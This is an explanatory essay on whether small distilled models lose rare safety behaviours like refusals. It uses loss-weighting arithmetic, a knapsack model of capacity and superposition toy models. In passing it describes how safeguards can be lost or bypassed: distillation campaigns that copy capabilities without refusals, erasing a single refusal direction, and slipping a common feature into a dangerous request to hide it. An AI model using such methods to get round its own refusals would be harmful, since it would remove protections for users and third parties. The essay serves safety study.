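# How limited capacity is allocated by loss weight, and whether rare high-stakes features get dropped

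## Distillation, capacity and the worry about rare inputs

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller or cheaper to run. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes distillation as an efficient way to move knowledge and skills from large models to small ones "with minimal performance loss". According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the leading AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers. However, a small overall loss in performance could be spread evenly across inputs or concentrated in a few of them.

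Suppose a large assistant model answers a million requests, nearly all of them about things like spreadsheets, recipes and cover letters. For one request, an ordinary helpful answer would do severe, irreversible harm, so the assistant has to refuse or hand the matter to a human, and it does. A company then trains a small student model to imitate the assistant, and the student agrees with its teacher almost everywhere. The student could agree this often whether it refuses the one dangerous request or answers it. Such a request is a high-stakes input, meaning an input on which a wrong response does severe or irreversible harm, however rarely the input occurs. There is a short argument that the refusal will be among the first things the small model loses.

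### What the student trains on

A teacher model can pass on its behaviour to a student through sampled answers or through output probabilities. With sampled answers, the student trains on the text of the teacher's replies to prompts. With output probabilities, the student can train to match the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at each position in a text. Suppose the teacher would begin its reply to a questionable request with "Sure" seven times in ten and "Sorry" three times in ten. A single sampled answer would contain only one of those words, so the student would get less information from it than from the probabilities of both. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) treats this difference as central to which properties a student inherits, since a student trained on samples can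 learn only from the surface of the teacher's text.

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained student models on a teacher's output probabilities because even the probabilities given to wrong answers are informative. A teacher that classifies images may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability it gives to a carrot, and the ratio reflects how the teacher generalises.

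Training adjusts the student network to lower its average loss over all the training examples. The loss on one example measures how far the student's output is from the target. For a language model, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the student gave to the right token, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69. If these were the only two examples, the average loss would be about 0.40.

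Hinton and colleagues ran into one consequence of this early on. Their teacher might give a handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. Those numbers contain real information about the shape of that particular 2, yet they have very little influence on the loss, because both are so close to zero. The remedy was to compute the probabilities as

q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

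where z_i is the network's raw score for answer i and T is a "temperature". Raising T above 1 flattens the distribution, so that the small entries count for more. This helps with improbable outputs on a common input. It does nothing to make an uncommon input more common.

### Capacity, features and coverage

Capacity is how much a model can represent. People measure it in several units, and a network can be short of any of them. One example is Muse Glimmer, a student that Meta distilled from its larger model Muse Spark and released in August 2026. The model card on Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page lists 29.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and a hidden dimension of 6,656 (the length of the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next). The smaller of the two compressed versions of its text model takes up 16.8 gigabytes, or about 134 billion bits.

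The effect of a capacity shortage is easier to see at a much smaller scale. Hinton and colleagues remark that a small model typically cannot match its teacher's probabilities exactly. When they cut a digit-recognising student to 30 units in each of its two hidden layers, intermediate temperatures worked best. They took this as a strong hint that a student much too small for its teacher's knowledge can do better when training ignores some of the teacher's scores, in this case the very low ones for unlikely answers.

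A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent and use, often as a direction in its activations (its units' values on a given input). Examples are "this text is in French" and "answering this request would do irreversible harm". Researchers can also plant a feature. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to reply with a fixed refusal whenever a prompt contained a trigger, such as the made-up word "BadMagic", and to behave normally otherwise. The trigger's presence is then a feature that the teacher uses and a student may or may not acquire. A student that doesn't acquire it gives the same sort of answer with or without the trigger.

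Coverage, meaning whether the training data contain any inputs on which a behaviour shows, is separate from capacity. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the data used to train a student. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of these occurred because the student's bias term for "3" was too low. Once the researchers raised it, the student recognised 98.6 per cent of the threes. It had evidently learned enough about what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for the other digits, which reflected how much each resembled a 3.

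Warnings about missing safeguards in copied models often concern coverage too. Anthropic reported that three other laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, and judged that models built this way are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. Frontier Model Forum more cautiously describes a risk that capabilities spread without the accompanying safety measures. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) repeats the concern. The campaigns targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, and the teacher would seldom refuse such prompts. A student trained on the replies would therefore see few refusals and could lack the safeguard whatever its size.

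### Repeated distillation as a safety proposal

Iterated amplification, a proposal for building safe AI, relies on repeated distillation. Christiano and Amodei presented it in *Amplifying AI training* as a way to train models on tasks that people can neither perform nor judge directly, and said that they had so far explored it only in a preliminary way. In the amplification step, a person or model uses many copies of the current model, which together make a stronger but slower overseer. For example, one copy might check the calendar and another the budget while others draft the reply, and the person combines their work. The team gives better answers than a single copy, but it is slow and expensive. In the distillation step, a new model is therefore trained to give the team's answers directly. Copies of the new model then make up the next team, and the cycle repeats. Safety depends on each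 distillation keeping what matters, because after the first round most of the overseer consists of distilled models. If a distilled model no longer refuses a request it should refuse, a team of its copies won't refuse it either unless the person in charge does.

### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

Training can offer an average-case guarantee, meaning that the model does well on the whole on inputs drawn from the training distribution. Paul Christiano, who devised the scheme, objects that this is not enough, because a powerful system might cause irreversible damage in a single failure. Safety requires a worst-case guarantee that covers every input. The model may still perform poorly on strange or improbable inputs, but it must never fail too badly. Christiano considers this one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with present methods could prove impossible, though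 he is hopeful about several remedies, such as training on failures that an adversary has found.

A numerical example shows the gap between the two guarantees. Suppose the small assistant gives the correct refusal a probability of only one in 20,000. The loss on that request is then about 10, which is very high for a single example. But if the request appears once in a million, it adds only 0.00001 to the average loss. If the assistant also handles dates slightly badly, adding 0.01 to the loss on one request in a hundred, that raises the average by 0.0001, ten times as much. Yet a service with ten million requests a day would receive the dangerous one about ten times daily. It might receive it more often, since hostile users can search for it, and an input's frequency in the training data doesn't limit how often people send it later.

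There are intermediate standards. A comment on *Worst case thinking in AI alignment* suggests quantile performance, which engineers know from percentile latency, where they promise that, say, 99 per cent of responses will arrive within a set time. Even a promise that covers 99.999 per cent of requests leaves out one in 100,000, so it could exclude ten kinds of request that each occur once in a million. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, would instead estimate how often the model will cause catastrophe and train until the estimate is acceptably small.

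Christiano wants a worst-case guarantee only against "malign" failures, in which a system keeps acting competently but pursues a goal that nobody intended. He thinks it is neither necessary nor possible to rule out every "benign" failure, in which a system makes a mistake because it meets a situation it cannot handle. The small assistant doesn't fit this distinction well. If it answers the dangerous request because it no longer recognizes the danger, the failure is benign in Christiano's sense, but it is still enough to do the harm.

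Developers mostly report averages. Meta compressed Muse Glimmer's weights to roughly four bits each, and the model card on Hugging Face reports an average degradation across 15 benchmarks of 0.2 per cent for one version and 1.0 per cent for the other. The 1.0 per cent average could mean that every score fell by 1 per cent, or that one score fell by 15 per cent and the rest did not change. A benchmark of a few thousand questions would also probably contain no one-in-a-million requests. The card does warn of minor quality differences "in edge cases".

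### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Capacity is limited. The student is too small to represent everything useful that its teacher represents.
2. Training allocates the student's capacity so as to lower the average loss.
3. Behaviours for rare catastrophic inputs add little to the average loss when they are missing.
4. So those behaviours go first.

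The last line is written as a conclusion, but it can be false even if the other lines are true, so it needs its own support.

Premise 1 is false for any student with spare capacity. A student may have spare capacity because it is as large as its teacher or because its task is easy, and poor performance alone does not show that a network has run out of capacity. Hinton and colleagues trained a digit recogniser with two hidden layers of 800 units each in the ordinary way, and it made 146 test errors. A network of the same size that also trained to match a larger teacher's probabilities made 74, and the teacher made 67. The first network's extra errors were therefore not caused by a shortage of units.

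Premise 2 could fail in two ways. The training procedure might use the network poorly, leaving capacity idle or filling it with things that don't reduce the loss. Or the developer might be minimising something other than the plain average loss over everyday inputs. Developers can multiply the loss on chosen examples by a weight, or add a training stage and make dangerous requests as common in it as they choose. For example, Meta's card for Muse Glimmer lists curated examples of correct safety behaviour and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that penalises policy violations.

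Premise 3 requires the rare behaviour to be separate from the common ones. If the same internal machinery produced both, removing it would also raise the loss on ordinary inputs, and the premise would be false. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Tang and Yen trained one copy of a model to accept a risk of human harm for the sake of an operational goal, and another copy to avoid it. Both copies then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and student models were trained only on the correct answers, in data that contained no harmful requests or refusals. In later tests where an objective conflicted with human welfare, one student model avoided the harmful action 59 per cent of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31 per cent after learning from the other, so something in the ordinary answers had passed the disposition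 on. However, the choice of teacher made no consistent difference on two benchmarks of compliance with harmful requests. The test scenarios also weren't one-in-a-million events, so the experiment shows how premise 3 might fail, but not that it does.

The remaining step is the one to line 4. A behaviour can contribute little to the average and still survive if it takes up almost no capacity. A refusal may need very little, since one stock sentence will do for many different dangers. Recognising the danger presumably takes more, depending on how much of the recognition the network already does for other purposes. The word "first" also implies a comparison with everything else the student could drop. A large teacher holds many things that matter even less to the loss, such as obscure dates and the spelling of rare surnames, and a student could lose many of these before it lost the refusal. It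 is also possible that the student drops nothing completely, and keeps less precise versions of many features instead of precise versions of a few.

The argument is hard to test because a failure on the rare request can have at least four causes: too little capacity, too little weight in the loss, no exposure in the training data, or an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) that learns rare cases badly. These causes look alike from outside but need different fixes. A larger student addresses only the shortage of capacity. Adding examples of the dangerous request supplies the missing exposure but also raises the request's share of the average loss, so an improvement does not by itself identify the cause.

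Comparing students of different sizes helps to separate the effect of limited capacity from other causes. In one experiment by Mansurov and colleagues, a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters refused 99 per cent of prompts that contained its trigger, a combination of common words. Students were then trained on its responses to ordinary prompts, with no examples of the triggered refusal. When they learned from output probabilities, a student of the teacher's size refused 69 per cent of triggered prompts and one with 0.6 billion parameters refused 19 per cent. Limited capacity could explain this gap, but so could other differences between the two models. When they learned from sampled answers, the figures were 3 per cent and zero, so even the student of the teacher's size lost almost all of the refusal behaviour.

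## How the training loss puts a value on each behaviour

The third premise of the argument says that a behaviour for a rare catastrophic input adds little to the average loss when it is missing. To work out how little, write the average loss as

L = Σ_x p(x) ℓ(x),

where p(x) is the probability of input x in the training distribution and ℓ(x) is the student's loss on that input. Suppose a feature i matters on a fraction f_i of inputs. Without the feature, the student has an excess loss of e_i on each of those inputs, and its loss on all other inputs stays the same. Leaving the feature out therefore raises the average loss by

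v_i = f_i × e_i.

This is the feature's value, in nats. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. One extra nat means that the student gives the right output a probability about 2.7 times lower.)

A small student should prioritise features by their value per unit of capacity, because some features take up more capacity than others. If feature i has value f_i e_i and takes up c_i units of capacity, its priority is f_i e_i / c_i. A less valuable feature can therefore come first if it takes up little enough capacity.

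### Filling a fixed budget

Let M be the student's total capacity and x_i the fraction of feature i that it represents, from 0 to 1. Average loss is lowest when Σ x_i f_i e_i is as large as possible subject to Σ x_i c_i ≤ M. This is a fractional knapsack problem, which is solved by ranking the features by value per unit of capacity, f_i e_i / c_i, and allocating capacity in that order until it runs out.

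To see why, suppose a student uses capacity on a feature worth 0.0002 per unit while a feature worth 0.0005 per unit is incomplete. Moving one unit of capacity to the more valuable feature would lower the average loss by 0.0003, so the original allocation was not optimal. The same reasoning rules out any allocation that uses capacity on a lower-ranked feature while a higher-ranked one is incomplete. The value per unit at which capacity runs out is the cutoff. The best student fully represents every feature above the cutoff and none below it. Ties aside, at most one feature, at the cutoff itself, is partly represented.

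Suppose three features, A, B and C, compete with many others for capacity in one student model. A might be handling dates correctly, B using the syntax of a less common programming language, and C refusing a high-stakes request.

| Feature | Frequency | Excess loss (nats) | Value | Cost (units) | Value per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 10 | 0.0005 |
| B | 0.001 | 2 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.001 |
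| C | 0.000001 | 8 | 0.000008 | 2 | 0.000004 |

Suppose competition from the other features puts the cutoff at 0.0001. A and B are well above it, so the student represents both in full. B ranks ahead of A despite its lower total value because it needs only a fifth as much capacity. C is below the cutoff by a factor of 25, so the student drops it. A loss weight above 25 on C's inputs would raise it above the cutoff.

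Including C would do very little damage to everyday performance. Its two units of capacity would have to come from features near the cutoff, which would raise the unweighted average loss by about 0.0002 nats. Ten thousand such safeguards, however, would raise it by about 2 nats if each added the same amount. The student in the example loses C only because the average loss is very slightly lower without it.

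C would also reach the cutoff if it were 25 times as frequent, occurring once in 40,000 inputs, or if it needed only 0.08 units of capacity instead of 2. A larger excess loss is much less likely to get it there, because the loss would have to rise from 8 nats to 200, which would mean giving the right first word of the refusal a probability of roughly 10⁻⁸⁷. A student without the feature would be very unlikely to assign a probability that low, because its training data would include other replies that begin with "Sorry". Since the loss is a logarithm, even a confident mistake usually adds only a handful of nats, which is too little to make up for a frequency of one in a million.

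A feature's value depends on its frequency times its loss, but the network does not share out capacity in proportion to that value, as people sometimes say. If A, B and C had 12 units to themselves, the best allocation would be 10 units for A, 2 for B and none for C. A proportional split would give A about 8.6 units, B about 3.4 and C about 0.014, leaving A short while B had more than it could use.

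The phrase is more accurate when returns diminish. The first unit of capacity may give a crude version of a feature, and later units may only refine it. In that case, the best student stops adding capacity to a feature once its marginal value (the fall in average loss from one more unit) drops to the cutoff, and more valuable features are represented more finely. A feature still gets no capacity if its first unit would reduce average loss by less than the cutoff.

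Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, use the same fractional knapsack to explain which facts language models memorise. In their analysis, when capacity and loss are both measured in bits, the value of each bit of capacity spent on an isolated fact is the fact's frequency. This is because a fact with ten bits of uncertainty takes ten bits to store and saves ten bits of loss each time it comes up. Like the A, B and C example, the analysis assumes that the model makes the best possible use of its capacity, which real training may not achieve.

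### The gap between loss and harm

The ratio f_i e_i / c_i has no term for harm. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, measures how low a probability the student assigns to the correct output. If that probability is one in 3,000, the loss is about 8 nats, whether the correct output is the spelling of a rare surname or the refusal of a request for a weapon.

A safe answer and a dangerous answer to the same request can even have the same loss. Suppose the teacher's sampled reply begins with "Sorry", and two students each give that word a probability of one in 3,000. One student puts nearly all the remaining probability on "I can't help with that", and the other puts it on the first line of the harmful instructions. Both have the same loss on that word, because cross-entropy with a single correct word depends only on the probability given to that word. Training on the teacher's output probabilities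 would give the two students somewhat different losses, provided the teacher also gave "I can't" some probability.

This gap would do no damage if the student could match the teacher perfectly. But the student lacks the capacity to do so, so it has to make errors somewhere, and the loss determines where. *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) illustrates the problem with a nuclear power plant operator who is unsure of the plant's temperature. The operator's full beliefs have one large peak at safe temperatures and a small one near the point of meltdown. Shutting the plant down is moderately bad, but leaving it on above the critical temperature is a disaster. In this example, the operator must summarise these beliefs with a single bell curve.

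The two standard ways to fit the curve both minimise a measure of mismatch called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but they average the mismatch over different distributions. Averaging over the bell curve gives a fit that covers the large peak and ignores the small one. Averaging over the full beliefs gives a wider curve, but it still underestimates the chance of a meltdown and leads the operator to the wrong decision. Distillation on output probabilities is closest to this second method, since minimising cross-entropy against a teacher also minimises the divergence averaged over the teacher's outputs. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues also fitted a curve using the loss from the decision itself. It described the temperature less accurately in some respects, but it led to the same decision as the full beliefs.

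A language model's average loss can fall even as its loss on rare words rises sharply. Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, trained models on the same data with vocabularies (the lists of words and word pieces into which a model divides text) of 24,000 to 196,000 entries. The models had 85 million parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The average loss was 3.179 nats with the smallest vocabulary and 3.136 with the largest. Loss on the 2,500 most frequent words fell by about 0.1 nats, while loss on the 20,000 rarest rose from 11.183 to 13.399, which corresponds to a roughly ninefold fall in the typical probability of the right word. The average still improved because the frequent words make up about three quarters of the text and the rare words hardly ever appear.

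Benchmarks wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Chung and Kim found that the same 2,500 words account for 72 to 78 per cent of the text in several common benchmarks, and the models with larger vocabularies scored better on average. Other researchers had reported that a more uneven vocabulary makes machine translation worse. Chung and Kim suggest this is because translation scores penalise every missing word, so a few mistranslated rare words can lower them sharply.

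However, enlarging the vocabulary doesn't reduce the model's capacity, and the loss on rare words probably rose in part because the model saw too few examples of each one. When Chung and Kim compared existing models of different sizes with a fixed vocabulary, going from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters cut the loss on frequent words from 4.48 to 3.38 nats without raising it on rare ones. The study is good evidence that average loss can fall while loss on rare words rises, but not that a shortage of capacity causes that rise.

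### When a rare behaviour reuses common features

The two units of capacity assigned to C are the most doubtful number in the example, because the student needs most of the same abilities for other requests. To refuse to help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, it has to recognise that the text is about an infectious disease, that the user wants instructions, and that the result could hurt people. It also has to know how to decline politely. Medical questions, recipes and everyday safety advice already require most of this, and a model has to decline many harmless requests that it can't fulfil. Two units might be right if the student built all of these abilities for that one refusal.

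If those features are already worth keeping for common inputs, C needs only enough capacity to connect them. Suppose this takes 0.05 units instead of 2. C's value is still 0.000008, but its value per unit is now 0.00016. That is above the cutoff of 0.0001, so the student keeps C, even though the dangerous request is just as rare and the loss is the same.

Frequency therefore has to be counted per feature, not per behaviour, because a feature's value is the total reduction in loss across every behaviour that uses it. Gu and colleagues count facts this way, so the frequency of a person's birth year includes every phrasing that states it, such as "was born in" and "came to this world in the year". For refusals, suppose one input in a thousand needs the same general machinery, counting harmful requests of all kinds. Suppose also that the excess loss without it is 8 nats and that it takes up 2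 units of capacity. The machinery is then worth 0.004 nats per unit, forty times the cutoff, even if each particular danger is far too rare to justify it alone.

There is some evidence that refusals share machinery. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction in the activations that controls refusal, and when they erased it, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. A single direction now looks too simple, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes four distinct directions that produce different styles of refusal. Four is still very few for a model whose layers have thousands of dimensions.

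*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) breaks refusal down further, using sparse autoencoders to split a model's activations into many separate features. Seven of the features behind refusal in a Gemma model, and ten in a Llama model, were common to every category of harm in the study. Other features belonged to particular categories, such as violence or drugs. Suppressing only these category-specific features did little to stop the Llama model refusing, probably because they act as indirect triggers for the shared ones. C would need little capacity under roughly this arrangement, with one general mechanism and many specific triggers.

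The features that trigger a refusal can be quite ordinary. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* reports experiments on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with three prompts close to the border between refusal and compliance. In the prompt about a laboratory experiment, the feature that could trigger a refusal represented infectious disease. A model presumably needs such a feature for any medical text.

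*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* gives a rough idea of how little the last step might require. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues wanted to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They used linear probes, which take a weighted sum of activations that the model computes anyway. The probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the model, with almost no extra computation. A probe on one layer of a model as wide as Muse Glimmer would need 6,656 weights, in a network of 29.6 billion parameters.

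I would not conclude from this that C is safe.

A probe can only detect what a model already computes, and a much smaller student model may compute less of it. Even a model that has the relevant features may still not refuse. The small Gemma model complied with all three borderline prompts, and refused only when the experimenters artificially strengthened features such as the one for infectious disease. A model learns to connect recognising a topic with refusing the request only if doing so lowers the loss enough on the rare input alone.

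Shared features also complicate the knapsack calculation. The student must both recognise a danger and know how to decline before either feature reduces the loss. Each feature's value therefore depends on whether the student has the other, so ranking them one at a time no longer guarantees the best result. Reuse helps most with dangers that resemble familiar ones. A request that is dangerous for an unusual reason, such as a harmless-looking combination of steps, may need detectors that common inputs don't use. Learning to decline it would then still take nearly 2 units of capacity, and the student would drop that behaviour.

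### Limited agents that minimise harm

Cross-entropy does not account for harm. Two lines of research on human decisions seem to disagree about whether a limited agent that cared directly about harm would prepare well for catastrophes.

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2014), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, model an agent who plans ahead for normal times and for a rare event. The agent can process only a fixed number of bits of information about what to do in the two situations. The damage from a wrong action is δ times the square of the error, where δ can differ between the situations. Attention to the rare event rises with the product of its probability, its δ, and the agent's initial uncertainty about the right action. If this product is small enough compared with the one for normal times, the agent gives the rare event no attention.

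When the agent divides attention between normal times and a rare event, the best division makes probability times expected damage equal in both. So if the rare event is a thousand times less likely than normal times, the expected damage from poor decisions is a thousand times larger when it happens. This holds even if mistakes in the rare event are especially damaging. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt compare this with the Fukushima accident, where staff had to vent a reactor without electricity and found that the emergency manual had no instructions for doing so.

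They also found that preparing for normal times helps only a little in the rare event unless the right actions in the two situations are strongly correlated. Even perfect knowledge of what to do in normal times removes only 25 per cent of the variance in the rare event if the correlation is 0.5, compared with 81 per cent if it is 0.9. By analogy, shared features that are only loosely relevant to a danger may do little to protect against it.

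*Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It shows that an agent who makes decisions by imagining a few possible outcomes does better to imagine them in proportion to their probability times how extreme they are, rather than their probability alone. Suppose that riding a motorcycle without a helmet has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster worth −1,000,000,000, while every other outcome is worth at most 1 in either direction. The expected value is about −1,000, so the agent should decline. An agent who imagined outcomes as often as they really occur would need almost 700,000 of them for an even chance of considering the disaster. With the weighting by extremity, each imagined outcome has a more than 99.8 per cent chance of being the disaster.

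Both results depend on probability multiplied by stakes. In the motorcycle example, the stakes are so high that the disaster dominates the calculation despite its rarity. Lieder and colleagues measure neglect by comparing the attention an event gets with its probability, whereas Maćkowiak and Wiederholt compare how badly the agent does in the rare event and in normal times. An agent can give an event far more attention than its probability alone would suggest and still be badly prepared for it.

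Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's formula shows both effects. Suppose an agent has four bits of attention to divide between normal times and a rare event that is a thousand times less likely, and is equally uncertain about both at the start. If mistakes do equal damage in both, the rare event gets nothing. If they do 100 times as much damage in the rare event, it gets about 1.2 of the four bits, or 29 per cent of the attention. That is far above its share of probability, but the expected damage when the event happens is still a thousand times larger than in normal times. Doubling the damage from mistakes in the rare event moves only another quarter of a bit to it, so attention is not proportional to the stakes.

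The tasks also differ, because the motorcyclist only needs to notice the disaster to decline, while the staff at Fukushima had to know how to vent the reactor. A refusal is more like the motorcyclist's decision, which is another reason to think it may need little capacity. People showed both tendencies in the experiment in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, giving rare outcomes too little weight and extreme ones too much. Rarity had a considerably larger effect, though its effect was weaker when the rare outcome was also extreme.

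Lieder and colleagues' agent imagines disasters unusually often, but gives each one less weight to correct for this. A developer could likewise show a student more dangerous requests than it would normally see. If the developer also scaled down the loss on each one to match, the student would be minimising the original average again, and C would still be worth only 0.000004 per unit of capacity if it took up as much capacity as before. Without that correction, showing the request more than 25 times as often would have much the same effect as a loss weight above 25.

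## Which features small superposition models keep

In the knapsack calculation, each feature took up a fixed amount of capacity. In a trained network, the amount depends on which other features share the space and how often they occur. Researchers have studied this in models small enough that the researchers can choose every feature and then see which ones the trained model keeps. These models tend to drop the features that matter least to the loss. But a rare feature can take up little capacity, because it seldom interferes with other features.

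### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built the best known of these models. Its input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero when the feature is absent and a random value between 0 and 1 when it is present. Features are called sparse if they are absent from most inputs and dense if they are present in most. The model has to copy the list to its output after squeezing it through a middle layer of only m numbers, where m is smaller than n:

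h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The matrix W gives each feature i a direction W_i in the middle layer, and h is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its value. To read feature i back, the model measures how far h extends along W_i and adds an adjustable number b_i, the bias. ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimise

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)².

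I_i, the importance of feature i, multiplies the squared error for that feature. It stands in for how useful the feature would be to the rest of a larger network.

If the directions are at right angles, the model can recover every feature perfectly, but only m directions can be at right angles in m dimensions. To represent more features, the model has to let directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, the readings of features that overlap with it change too. Without the ReLU, the harm from interference always outweighs the benefit of representing more features, so the best model keeps the m most important features and ignores the rest. The ReLU makes superposition worthwhile by setting negative interference to zero, and a slightly negative bias lets it remove small positive interference too.

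Elhage and colleagues trained a small model to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Making every feature rarer led the model to keep more of them, including the least important. Interference causes most of its error when several features are present at once, which happens less often when all of them are rare.

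### Ignored, shared or dedicated

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The model can store only the first feature, store only the second, or store both in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues varied how sparse the features were and how important the second was compared with the first, and found sharp boundaries between these outcomes.

The boundaries follow from the losses of the three arrangements. Suppose both features have frequency p. Ignoring a feature of importance I adds I(p/3 − p²/4) to the loss. Here p/3 is the average square of the feature, and p²/4 is how much the model reduces the error by always outputting the feature's average value through the bias. Storing the two features in opposite directions causes no error unless both are present. When both are present, the model outputs zero for the one with the smaller value and too low a value for the other,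 which gives an average squared error of 1/6 on each. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, the loss from sharing is (1 + I)p²/6. This is the lowest of the three losses when I is between 1/(2/p − 2.5) and 2/p − 2.5.

| Frequency of each feature | Second feature ignored if its importance is below | Second feature gets the whole dimension if its importance is above |
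|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 17.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0051 | 197.5 |

Each of these losses changes smoothly with importance, but the best arrangement switches abruptly where two of the losses cross. The thresholds are approximate because the model can also use intermediate weights. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, except for the biases, and found that some of the transitions are gradual. He also found another arrangement for dense, important features, in which both features point in the same direction and the model can't distinguish them.

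The same calculation works for a rare feature that shares a dimension with a common one. Let their frequencies be p_r and p_c, and let both have importance 1. Representing the rare feature reduces the loss by about p_r/3, while collisions with the common one increase it by p_r p_c/3. The ratio of the reduction to the increase is 1/p_c, which doesn't depend on p_r. If the common feature is present in a tenth of inputs, the reduction is ten times the increase, whether the rare feature occurs once in a hundred inputs or once in a million. The model therefore keeps the rare feature as long as no other feature is competing for its place.

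The rare feature is still unreliable. The common feature accompanies it a tenth of the time and has the larger value in half of those cases, so the rare feature reads as zero. If the rare feature were the sign of a dangerous request, the model would miss 5 per cent of such requests, with almost no increase in its average loss. Someone who knew about the overlap could also exploit it by adding the common feature to a dangerous request. Elhage and colleagues found that their models became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors) as superposition formed.

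### Making one feature rarer

In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues changed the frequency of one feature. They started with five equally important features, each present in 5 per cent of inputs, which the model arranged as a regular pentagon in two dimensions. As they made one feature rarer, the other four moved towards it and left it less space. When it was present in roughly 2 per cent of inputs, about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best model dropped it completely, and the other four abruptly rearranged into two opposite pairs.

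The feature at 2 per cent is dropped here, although a far rarer one can survive opposite a common partner, because two dimensions have room for only two opposite pairs. If the fifth feature pointed midway between two of the others, it would overlap with each by 0.71. Whenever it appeared, it would produce two false readings that together add as much loss as leaving it out. The other four therefore have to move to make room for it, forming a pentagon in which neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31. That makes the model less accurate on inputs where those four are present, so the added loss depends on their frequency, while the benefit depends on the frequency of the fifth. Whether the model keeps a feature therefore depends on how rare it is compared with its competitors, and can't be determined from a frequency of one in a million alone.

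Features compete less in a wider model, because a space with many dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of model on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with 50 present at a time on average. Narrow models still represented some features and left out the rest, while models with 350 dimensions or more represented all 10,000. In their analysis, the width needed to represent every feature grows roughly as E ln(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number present at once, so the width depends much less on n than on E.

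Guo and colleagues also tried unequal frequencies. As they widened the model, it represented the most frequent features first and the rarest last. It needed more width to represent every feature than when frequencies were equal, but above that width it dropped none. The frequent features occupied more of the space and had less interference. This threshold was clear only when frequencies were moderately unequal. When frequencies fell off very steeply, the directions became gradually shorter from common features to rare ones, with no clean division between features the model kept and features it ignored.

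### A formula for dividing up capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)².

The numerator measures the length of the feature's own direction, and the denominator adds to this the feature's overlaps with all the others. A feature that overlaps with no others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in a pair pointing in opposite directions has 1/2, each of five features arranged as a regular pentagon has 2/5, and an ignored feature has 0. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions.

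When capacity has diminishing returns, the best allocation follows the knapsack's cutoff rule. The marginal value of capacity is the same for all features with a capacity between 0 and 1. It may be higher for features with a full dimension, and it is lower for ignored features, even for their first bit of capacity. If each bit of capacity instead makes the next more useful, each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing.

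To get an explicit formula, Scherlis and colleagues used a different toy model, which computes a single number from its inputs instead of copying them. The right answer is y = Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. The model has D dimensions and can add up only D squares, each of a weighted sum of the inputs. Every feature has an average of zero, a variance of 1 and the same kurtosis k, which is the average of its fourth power. Kurtosis is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. If the values are spread evenly around zero when the feature is present, k = 9/(5p), so a kurtosis of 11 means that the feature is present about 16 per cent of the time. For k above 3, the best allocation is

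C_i = ((k − 1)/(k − 3)) × (v_i/λ) − 2/(k − 3),

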